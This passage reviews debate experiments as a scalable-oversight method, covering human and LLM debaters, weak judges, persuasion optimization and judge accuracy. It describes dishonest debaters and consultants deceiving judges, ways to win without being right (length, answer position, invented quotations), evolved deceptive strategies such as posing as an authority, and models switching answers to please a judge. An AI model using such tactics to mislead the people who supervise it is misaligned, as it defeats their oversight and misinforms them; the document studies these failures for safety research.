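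Judges' final confidence matched their accuracy more closely in debate, where the average gap was 0.11, than in consultancy, where it was 0.17. Even so, when judges were at least 95% sure in a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so the typical consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering 50% and stopping immediately. Extra rounds lowered these judges' scores by only about 0.2 points, and confident mistakes cancelled out the rest of their gains.

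### How the dishonest side won

The debater with the wrong answer won 16% of the debates, while consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues read the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the reasons, often more than one per case. Each format had only about two dozen such cases, so a single case changes the percentage for a given reason by about four points.

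| Reason for the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | n/a | 52% |

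Rhetoric in the narrow sense accounts for about two of the lost debates. Careless judges and honest debaters who missed their best evidence caused far more of the losses. The false intuitions are closer to what Irving and colleagues worried about, that people believe what they want to hear, although these judges had no strong opinion about the story beforehand. The figure for rhetoric may be too low, because a judge swayed by a confident tone may not know it, and someone reading the transcript afterwards may not notice it either.

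In one debate, the honest debater, who was defending the right answer, lost because they lied. In the story, a spy named Evelyn has to deceive an enemy officer, and the right answer was that the officer trusted her. The honest debater falsely blamed another woman for a killing Evelyn committed. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues had wanted judges to punish every exposed lie. Michael and colleagues didn't impose this rule, partly because honest debaters make mistakes, but their judges usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Punishing lies helps judges reach the right answer only if honest debaters have learned not to lie.

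Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, though they had been in earlier human debates at OpenAI about counterintuitive physics questions. Disputes about a story more often come down to a few passages that debaters can quote.

Some judges did much better than others. The best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, and each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Picking out the best judges after seeing the results overstates their skill, but the differences between judges fit Byrnes's view that a test of debate should use an unusually good judge.

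### What the quotations contributed

Judges did worse in consultancy than in debate even though they saw more of the story, so quotations alone can't explain debate's advantage. Consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story over a whole session (5.8% against 3.5%). Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to back up every claim because nobody can challenge it, whereas in debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it.

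The researchers chose one question to illustrate the difference. It asked whether Pashkov, a Russian spy who sells weapons to two Cubans, wanted to make trouble for the Americans or wanted a scapegoat. He wanted a scapegoat, though he does tell the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States," which suggests the other answer. The honest side replied with a later passage in which Pashkov gets the Cubans blamed by leaving an invoice he took from them in a stolen car. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the right answer.

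A consultant defending the wrong answer to the same question kept returning to the remark about a disturbance. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but left out the planted invoice. After eleven statements from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting something was missing.

A persistent judge can sometimes uncover evidence that an opposing debater would have pointed out. In another consultancy, about prisoners who have their bodies altered to work on other planets, the consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quoted passages and insisted on seeing the missing text, which showed that hardly anyone wanted the alteration and that convicts accepted it to shorten their prison sentences. The judge got the answer right, but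 Michael and colleagues say this was unusual for a consultancy.

These cases suggest that quotations are valuable because they make refutation possible. But every format allowed quotations, so the experiment can't show how well debate would work without them. Debate may work quite differently on questions that no short passage can settle, or when the judge sees everything the debaters see.

### GPT-4 and the effect of skill

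The researchers also replaced the experts with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but kept human judges. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much new text as the humans, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. It also engaged less with its opponent's arguments.

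GPT-4 was even worse at deceiving judges. In its consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended a right one. Some judges learned to ask for a summary of the whole story, because GPT-4 might then reveal the answer it was supposed to argue against.

| | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy | Consultant wins when right | Consultant wins when wrong |
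|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 13% |
| Humans | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 40% |

(The 88% follows from the other human figures if consultants defended the right answer half the time.)

Without an opponent, the human experts, who were more skilled than GPT-4, won more often than it did on both sides, but their advantage was about twice as large for wrong answers. In debate, judges were more accurate with the human experts, so the honest side gained more. Debate's supporters hope for this pattern, and it is weak evidence against version (b), in which more persuasive debaters make judges less accurate. The evidence is weak because the differences between GPT-4 and the human experts were not significant in either format, and they may not have come from skill alone. GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and honest, which may have made it unusually bad at defending falsehoods.

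The errors also suggest that more skilled participants would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Nearly half of the lost debates involved evidence that a more skilled honest debater would have used, while over half of the failed consultancies involved hidden evidence, which a more skilled liar would hide better. But dishonest debaters could improve too. In one debate from a random sample of the transcripts, the dishonest side's second and last argument was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy". Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed winning strategies for liars or given up looking for them too soon.

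Someone asked about manipulation after a talk the following year, and Michael (2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*) replied that a debater rewarded for winning may well try to lie, and that "we have to rely on" the other debater to point it out. Judges could also refuse to believe debaters who break agreed rules of good faith. In the student debates, opponents did expose many lies, but the students had far less practice than an AI gets in training. Michael and colleagues concluded that finding the best dishonest strategies, if any exist, would take much stronger pressure to win, which might become practical only with AI debaters.

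## Language models selected for persuasiveness, 2024

In late 2023, Khan and colleagues began optimizing AI debaters more strongly to win. They made language models more persuasive without using any information about which answers were correct, and judges became more accurate. This result is the main evidence against version (b) of the prediction, that optimizing debaters to win lowers judge accuracy.

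### Three rounds and a quotation checker

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY's hard subset and kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly. As in the NYU experiments, only the debaters could read the stories.

Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time in each round and saw only the arguments from earlier rounds, so neither could reply to the other's final argument. Their instructions advised them to open with a case that made sense to someone who hadn't read the story, attack the opponent's argument in the second round and defend their own in the third. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol.

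The researchers set these limits because judge models favour long arguments, even when they are worse. Models' ratings rose when they could aim for 200 or 300 words instead of 100. Judge models also tended to favour the answer in a certain position, so the researchers ran each judgement twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Both biases support version (a), that presentation alone can move a judge, at least when the judge is a model.

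Debaters put their quotations between tags, and a program searched the story for the exact words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled each quotation verified or unverified, and the researchers instructed the judge model to trust only verified ones. The judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones until the researchers rewrote the instructions.

### Choosing the most convincing draft

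The main method for making a debater more persuasive was best-of-N, in which the debater wrote N drafts of its next argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which like the judge had not seen the story, read each draft beside a placeholder reply ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong") and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was right. The draft with the highest estimate went into the debate. The scoring model was not given the correct answer, so the procedure selected for persuasiveness alone.

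A second method, critique-and-refinement, adds a critic that has read the story. The critic writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft to address it. This also made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N with the same number of model calls.

The researchers created 20 debaters by applying these methods in different amounts to four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3). They ran a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs players of similar standing so that they don't all have to play each other. Each debater played four opponents over 291 questions and argued both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers used the win rates to calculate each debater's Elo ratings, overall and by side. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions to measure the judge's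 accuracy.

### Accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. As the formula for self-play implies, judges were also more accurate when a highly rated debater argued against a copy of itself. The next table shows how often judges were right when GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 drafts, wrote the arguments.

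| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

(The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the comparison is rough.)

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story. On the larger set of 400 questions, debate gave it about 60% of the improvement it would have gained from reading.

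Selection had the opposite effect in consultancy, where judge accuracy fell as N rose. Consultants won more often, but their gains came disproportionately from arguing for wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which developers had tuned with RLHF, already argued well for right answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. A ceiling effect may also have contributed, since a consultant that already wins nearly every case when arguing for the right answer can add few wins except when arguing for the wrong one.

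The critics were therefore correct about an AI with no opponent, since selecting for persuasiveness made it better at misleading the judge. The models, questions and selection method were largely the same in debate and consultancy, so the opponent is the most plausible reason that accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. Similarly, taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo as judge raised its accuracy by 4 points in debate, while extra votes lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy.

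### People as judges

For the human trial, the researchers trained 30 people as judges and dropped those who agreed least with the others or explained their verdicts poorly, which left 21. They didn't select for accuracy because they wanted to test supervision without an answer key. In the final test of 953 judgements on 47 questions, the judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Letting them question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

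People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. In the NYU debates, high confidence had been a less reliable sign of accuracy.

Khan and colleagues read every case that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. The judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25%, and a false intuition misled the judge in only 5%. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the important evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The NYU transcripts had shown the same pattern less strongly.

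When the researchers pooled up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling helps only if judges tend not to make the same mistakes, and here they mostly didn't. This bears on Yudkowsky's objection, which was about misconceptions that judges share. But each judge had read a freshly generated debate, so pooling cancelled out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. People are also unlikely to share a misconception about a story that none of them has read.

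The evidence that *more persuasive* debaters help human judges is much weaker than the evidence that debate helps them. The researchers tested two weaker debaters with people, Claude 2.1 choosing from 4 drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16. Human judges were less accurate with either one than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend with model judges would predict. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, even though model judges had rated Claude 139 points higher. This suggests that people and models find different things persuasive.

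Selecting debaters for persuasiveness may have done little to improve human judges' accuracy. The researchers ran seven smaller trials before the final one, starting with an older version of GPT-4 and no selection. Accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, so it was at least 86% with unselected debaters, compared with 88% with the most heavily selected ones. These results don't show an effect of selection, though a modest one could be hidden because the questions differed from trial to trial.

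### Sixteen drafts compared with training

In an online discussion of the results, Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, called choosing the best of 16 drafts a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but said that actual training would allow far more optimization.

Suppose one draft in a thousand contained a trick that always fooled the judge. A batch of 16 drafts would include it 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁶), and the odds would be the same in the next debate. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would make the trick more likely each time it won. Best-of-16 selection is therefore a poor test for the rare tricks that critics expect training to find.

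In the tournament, selection made little difference to the best model. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts beat GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 4 in only 53% of debates. Going to 32 drafts brought no further gain, though those drafts were also made more random, which may have hurt. Selection helped the weakest model more. GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts won 77% of debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo without selection. But the choice of model mattered most. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 32 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 8 in 82% of debates.

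Much of the trend across the 20 debaters therefore reflects differences between better and worse models. A better model is presumably more persuasive partly because it understands the story and finds the decisive passage, which also helps the judge. Version (b) concerns what happens when the same model learns to win more debates. The relevant evidence is the smaller comparison within GPT-4-Turbo and within Claude 2.1, where accuracy also rose with the number of drafts, but over a much narrower range of persuasiveness.

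The scoring model and the judge were both GPT-4-Turbo, so the gain might have come from a quirk they shared. Two further experiments largely address this concern. When Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates, accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings, even though neither model had been used to select the drafts. When the researchers chose drafts with a different scorer, GPT-4 before its RLHF tuning, accuracy fell. Tailoring arguments to the actual judge therefore worked better than tailoring them to another model, although critics would expect it to be harmful. However, the untuned scorer had a strong position bias, so it may have chosen worse drafts.

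Neither experiment shows what greater pressure to persuade would do. The researchers had found three ways to win without being right (writing at length, benefiting from the answer's position and inventing quotations) and had blocked or reduced all three before their main measurements. Training would reward a debater for finding any they had missed. Version (c), the claim that debaters in training learn to hack the judge before they learn to argue for the truth, therefore remained open until researchers trained debaters.

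In a small course project, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming repeated part of the experiment using debaters not optimized for persuasiveness and found that debate could still help.

### Weaker judges gained less

In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The judge could not read the story but could reason as well as the debaters. When a developer uses debate to supervise a more capable AI, the judge will reason less well than the debaters.

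Weaker judges were less accurate. According to Valentine, debate greatly helped GPT-4-Turbo, helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had no clear effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the larger question set, debate beat consultancy for every judge, but by a wider margin with stronger judges. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest judge, dropped significantly after two rounds of debate, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady for up to six.

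These results fit the suggestion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate helps only above some threshold of judging ability. The 2024 paper describes the protocol as robust to variation in judge skill. This is fair in that accuracy rose with persuasiveness for all three model judges, but the increase is of limited use if a judge starts near chance. The human results are more encouraging, because people were more accurate than every model judge under every protocol.

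### Quotations give the truth an anchor

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, which made it easier for debaters defending a wrong answer to lie.

The quotations in this experiment favoured the truth, but adding the debaters' own prose partly undid that advantage. Accuracy fell, which means the prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept it because people would find a bare list of quotations unnatural. This result is close to what the critics feared, although the net effect of debate was still strongly positive.

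Within each family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and weaker ones were more likely to invent them. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. A debater facing such judges therefore becomes more persuasive largely by finding better passages. Elasky and colleagues similarly say that debate can beat consultancy on texts hidden from the judge because it brings evidence from the passage to the judge's attention.

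The tests don't rule out this objection. The researchers warn in the paper's discussion that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to discover it. They expect useful debates to rest on something that can be checked, such as trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. Their early attempts at debate without a hidden text mostly failed to help the judge.

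### Are the models just bad at lying?

Developers tune chat models to be honest, so the truth advantage may exist only because these models defend falsehoods badly. If so, it is weak evidence about debate between AIs that are willing to deceive.

The models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer, despite instructions not to, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. Telling the debater with the wrong answer how to deceive made judges more accurate, usually because the debater then admitted that its answer was wrong. Critique-and-refinement led to more concessions when a critic made demands that no defender of the wrong answer could meet.

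To limit this, Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers that had some support in the story, gave both sides the same instructions, and revised those instructions to raise the debaters' win rates instead of the judge's accuracy. A debater that concedes loses matches, so revising for win rates discouraged concessions, while revising for accuracy would have encouraged them.

Three findings suggest that honesty tuning can't be the whole explanation. The same models misled judges fairly often as consultants, and selection made them better at it, so they could argue for falsehoods when no opponent replied. Drafts for wrong answers also varied more in persuasiveness than drafts for right ones, so best-of-16 selection should have been especially good at removing the weak arguments for wrong answers that honesty tuning produces, but the truth advantage still grew. The human debaters at NYU,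 who had no such tuning, also won far more often when defending the right answer than the wrong one.

Honesty tuning may still have contributed substantially to the truthful side's advantage. Selection can only choose among the drafts a tuned model produces, and tuning might make a model better at exposing lies than at telling them. The paper includes no debates between models without honesty tuning, and it leaves open whether debate would work for deceptive models. Two studies from October 2025 bear on where the advantage comes from, though neither used such models.

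### Strategies evolved to win

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared selecting for persuasion with selecting for correctness. They left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions that told a debater how to argue. The first generation had 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were as short as "You lie". For 20 generations, the debaters competed over QuALITY questions, the lower-rated half of each family was discarded, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest.

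In one version of the experiment, an instruction's rating depended on winning debates. In the other, instructions worked in pairs, and a pair's rating depended on how often the judge chose the correct answer. The researchers then tested the best 15 entries from each version on new questions. Their main measure was the generalization gap, accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on the new ones. A large positive gap means the instructions had fitted the training questions too closely.

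The table gives each gap in percentage points, first for selection by persuasion and then for selection by correctness. The columns are three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, in billions of parameters.

| Training questions | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
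| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Selection by persuasion had the smaller gap in accuracy between old and new questions in 10 of the 12 conditions, and it often matched or beat selection by correctness on the new questions. But the largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from training on just three questions, where a pair of instructions can score well by luck. With 100 questions, the differences are small and don't consistently favor either method. A small gap also doesn't mean high accuracy, because a strategy that does equally badly on old and new questions has a gap of zero.

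More relevant to the prediction, Reedi and colleagues found that instructions with higher persuasion ratings led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 in the smallest model. The judge's instructions don't mention checked quotations, so the link may not depend on them. However, two features of the design made this link easier to find. The correlation includes a seventh family of strategies that the researchers bred to lose, and a group of very bad debaters can produce a strong correlation by itself. The wrong answer in each debate was also the next option in the dataset, not the most tempting one, so it was probably easier to refute than the wrong answers in the 2024 study.

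Debaters had to argue both sides under every instruction, so no instruction could raise its rating just by favouring right answers. If the judge does better than chance when both debaters use the same strategy, the story may support the right answer more strongly, or the model may be better at defending what is true. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because RLHF-style tuning had shaped the Qwen models too.

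The study by Reedi and colleagues shows that pressure to win can favour manipulation. In an example run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then, sample instructions from the deception family had developed into advice to pose as the leading authority and claim broad expert consensus. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't optimize for persuasion alone. Twenty generations may have been too few to show whether accuracy would eventually suffer.

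### Arguing for what the debater believes

A model that has read a story usually believes the right answer, so the truth advantage might arise because models argue better for whatever they believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models for their views several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated one another from both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

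All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, part of the advantage in the QuALITY debates may come from the debaters' beliefs. Where those beliefs are wrong, a debater sincerely defending a falsehood would have the advantage over an opponent defending a truth it didn't believe.

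A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favored positions it already agreed with. On a given question, it sided with the same position in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which debater argued for it. Some questions were fairly easy, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If Haiku shared the debaters' views on most of the questions, the side that matched those views would have won without arguing any better.

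GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without information about the debaters' beliefs, and it rated those written against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. This is evidence against the idea that models argue weakly for positions they reject. Unlike the truth advantage in the 2024 tournament, the belief advantage didn't grow with a debater's overall strength. In debates where the two sides spoke in turn, it was relatively small for both the strongest debater, OpenAI's o3, and the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash.

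The models could also choose a side in some debates. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook clashed with a model's view, the model often switched to the position the judge would like. It rarely switched without such a description. Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters free to choose their answers would have no need to lie, but these debaters often chose answers to suit the judge.

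Testing whether the advantage comes from the evidence or from the debaters' beliefs would require checkable questions on which the debaters are confidently wrong. The debater assigned the right answer should still tend to win if the advantage comes from the evidence, but if it comes from belief, debate would lead the judge to share the debaters' mistake.

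## Judges who see everything the debaters see

Some of the gain that Khan and colleagues found in debates about stories the judge couldn't read came from giving the judge evidence rather than from argument. Someone supervising a very capable AI may have all the same documents as the AI and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Debaters can then help only by pointing out something in material the judge already has.

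### Nine tasks in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine sets of questions, and each question had two possible answers. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These five covered general exam questions, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, school mathematics and formal logic. The answers to the mathematics questions were short programs, and only one of the two computed the right result. The ninth set had college-level questions with images. An overlapping team later wrote the 2026 paper on debate training.

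The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, which argued for three rounds and picked the most persuasive of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. All these models are now several generations old.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But a judge who sees everything the debaters see may well find the answer on their own, so debate also has to beat direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without hearing any arguments. The table compares debate with direct answering on the text-only tasks.

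| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because they were weaker than the debaters but able to follow their arguments. When these judges saw everything, debate helped a little or not at all. Gemini Pro 1.5, in the last row, judged less accurately after hearing both sides than it did alone, so on balance the arguments misled it. The researchers suspect that developers tune models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and that some training in judging might fix the problem.

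### Better debaters, similar verdicts

The researchers also gave Elo ratings to five debaters of different strengths, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge. When the text was hidden from the judge, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than in the earlier QuALITY study. When the judge saw everything, the debaters' ratings differed less and accuracy barely changed. Every debater argued better for right answers than for wrong ones, but on these tasks this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. These results are evidence against version (b) of the prediction, that optimizing debaters to win lowers accuracy, but they offer little evidence that more persuasive debaters raise it.

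The truth advantage is also weaker evidence that debate favors truth when the judge can see everything the debaters see. A judge that could answer correctly without the debate will tend to vote for the correct answer whoever argues for it. Refutation can't explain the advantage, because each side in the rated debates wrote only an opening argument, without seeing the other's.

Choosing from four drafts instead of using a single one seemed to make Gemini Pro 1.5 more persuasive but didn't significantly change judge accuracy. Cutting debates from three rounds to one didn't significantly change accuracy either. Kenton and colleagues call both results mildly negative signs for debate as a training method.

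In some of the failures, more argument didn't help because the judge couldn't use a correct refutation. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic problems, in which the judge had to decide what followed from a list of premises. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

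The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and the dishonest side had more influence on the outcome. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two more, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

### When the AI picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also tested the proposal in *Open consultancy* and added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent has to defend the other. They reused existing consultancies and debates, keeping those in which the answer assigned to Gemini Pro 1.5 matched the one it gave when asked the question directly. Its direct answers were right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions that the judge could see in full and 71% of the image questions.

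The lone consultant convinced judges about equally whether it chose the right or wrong answer. In open debate, judges followed the AI's choice slightly less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose an AI chooses correctly 84% of the time. A judge who always follows it is right 84% of the time and catches none of its mistakes. Now suppose, to use invented figures, that an opponent's arguments lead the judge to accept 90% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones:

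$$0.84\times0.90+0.16\times0.50=0.836$$

Accuracy is almost the same, but the second judge rejects half of the mistakes. Training on its verdicts would favour right answers, rather than rewarding the AI's mistakes just as much, as training on the first judge's verdicts would.

In the experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in open debate and open consultancy when it could see everything the debaters saw. Weaker judges were more accurate in consultancy than in debate, and so were judges in general when the text was hidden from them. These judges would have scored well by trusting the AI, because it was usually right. But a judge who always trusts the AI is only as accurate as the AI's choices, and a supervisor who relies on that trust has no way to notice when those choices get worse.

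In the online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that an AI trained to be as convincing as possible might do better by arguing for something other than what it believes. Gemini Pro 1.5 had chosen its answers without having to convince a judge, so the experiment couldn't show whether pressure to win would have changed them.

Making models defend assigned answers also causes problems. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in 2024 in which people with no programming experience judged what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

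### A false alarm, at least in part

Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, let every participant choose its own position instead of assigning sides. In February 2026, they reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one.

The worst case was a coding task in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and the weaker GPT-5-nano could approve both, one or neither. It approved 30% of the faulty programs when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancies and 90% after debates. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when two confident models answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. That would explain the increase even though no one had trained the debaters to mislead.

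Elasky and colleagues later blamed faulty tests and ambiguous instructions for that result. They found problems in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. The February experiment had used a partly cleaned version of that benchmark. One task asked for a series of dates that included both endpoints. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so the benchmark counted a reasonable verdict as an error.

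Bad tests can't explain all of the losses. Only eight of the 16 conditions used the coding tasks, so at least three of debate's 11 losses came from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with exact answers. Debate's one win came from the same puzzles, when debaters kept the best of four candidate speeches. This selection raised judge accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern with stories hidden from the judges. On the coding tasks, though, selection helped consultancy slightly more than debate in two comparisons.

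### A critic who may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tried again with 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. After two further rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Both debaters can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees with it.

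The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones. If a proposer is right 61% of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the team's updated account from June, gives these scores:

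| Debaters → judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 72 | 77 | 90 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62 | 62 | 76 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66 | 69 | 85 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 79 | 78 | 77 | 79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 73 | 74 | 75 | 74 |

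Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with Gemini and with the larger Qwen models, and by 15.7 points with Claude. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. The Gemini judge approved wrong solutions in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates.

Debate helped only when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's own. With only five pairs, the researchers can't fully separate this explanation from general differences in ability.

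Another test fits the explanation. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, but the consultancy score rose because the larger judge needed less help.

The judge also has to check what the critic says. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A judge who saw only the solution tried the sample inputs and approved it. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a total of at least 5, while the program would also accept 3 or 4. The judge worked through a new test case and rejected the program.

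The gpt-oss judge failed at the same kind of check. A critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge replied that the program handled this input as a special case, though the code contained no such case, and approved it with 99% confidence. Overall, this judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts it reached in consultancy but only 31% of those it reached in debate. (Another AI model read the transcripts to produce these figures, and no person checked its labels.)

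Even a judge that checks can depend heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because critics err on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny. Critics also invented flaws in correct solutions on 3% to 11% of the programming problems, but on under 2% of the puzzles. A false account of how code runs can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run the code.

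### How little the rebuttals added

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict more often. Rebuttals turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections, but its error rate stayed almost the same. This gives some support to version (a), that presentation can sway judges, although the rebuttals also contained new arguments.

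The June update added mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy for two of the three pairs of models. This was mostly because consultancy misled the judges. All three scored 7 to 11 points lower after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. Compared with seeing the solution alone, full debate raised the score by 5 points for one pair, left it about the same for the second and lowered it by 5 points for the third.

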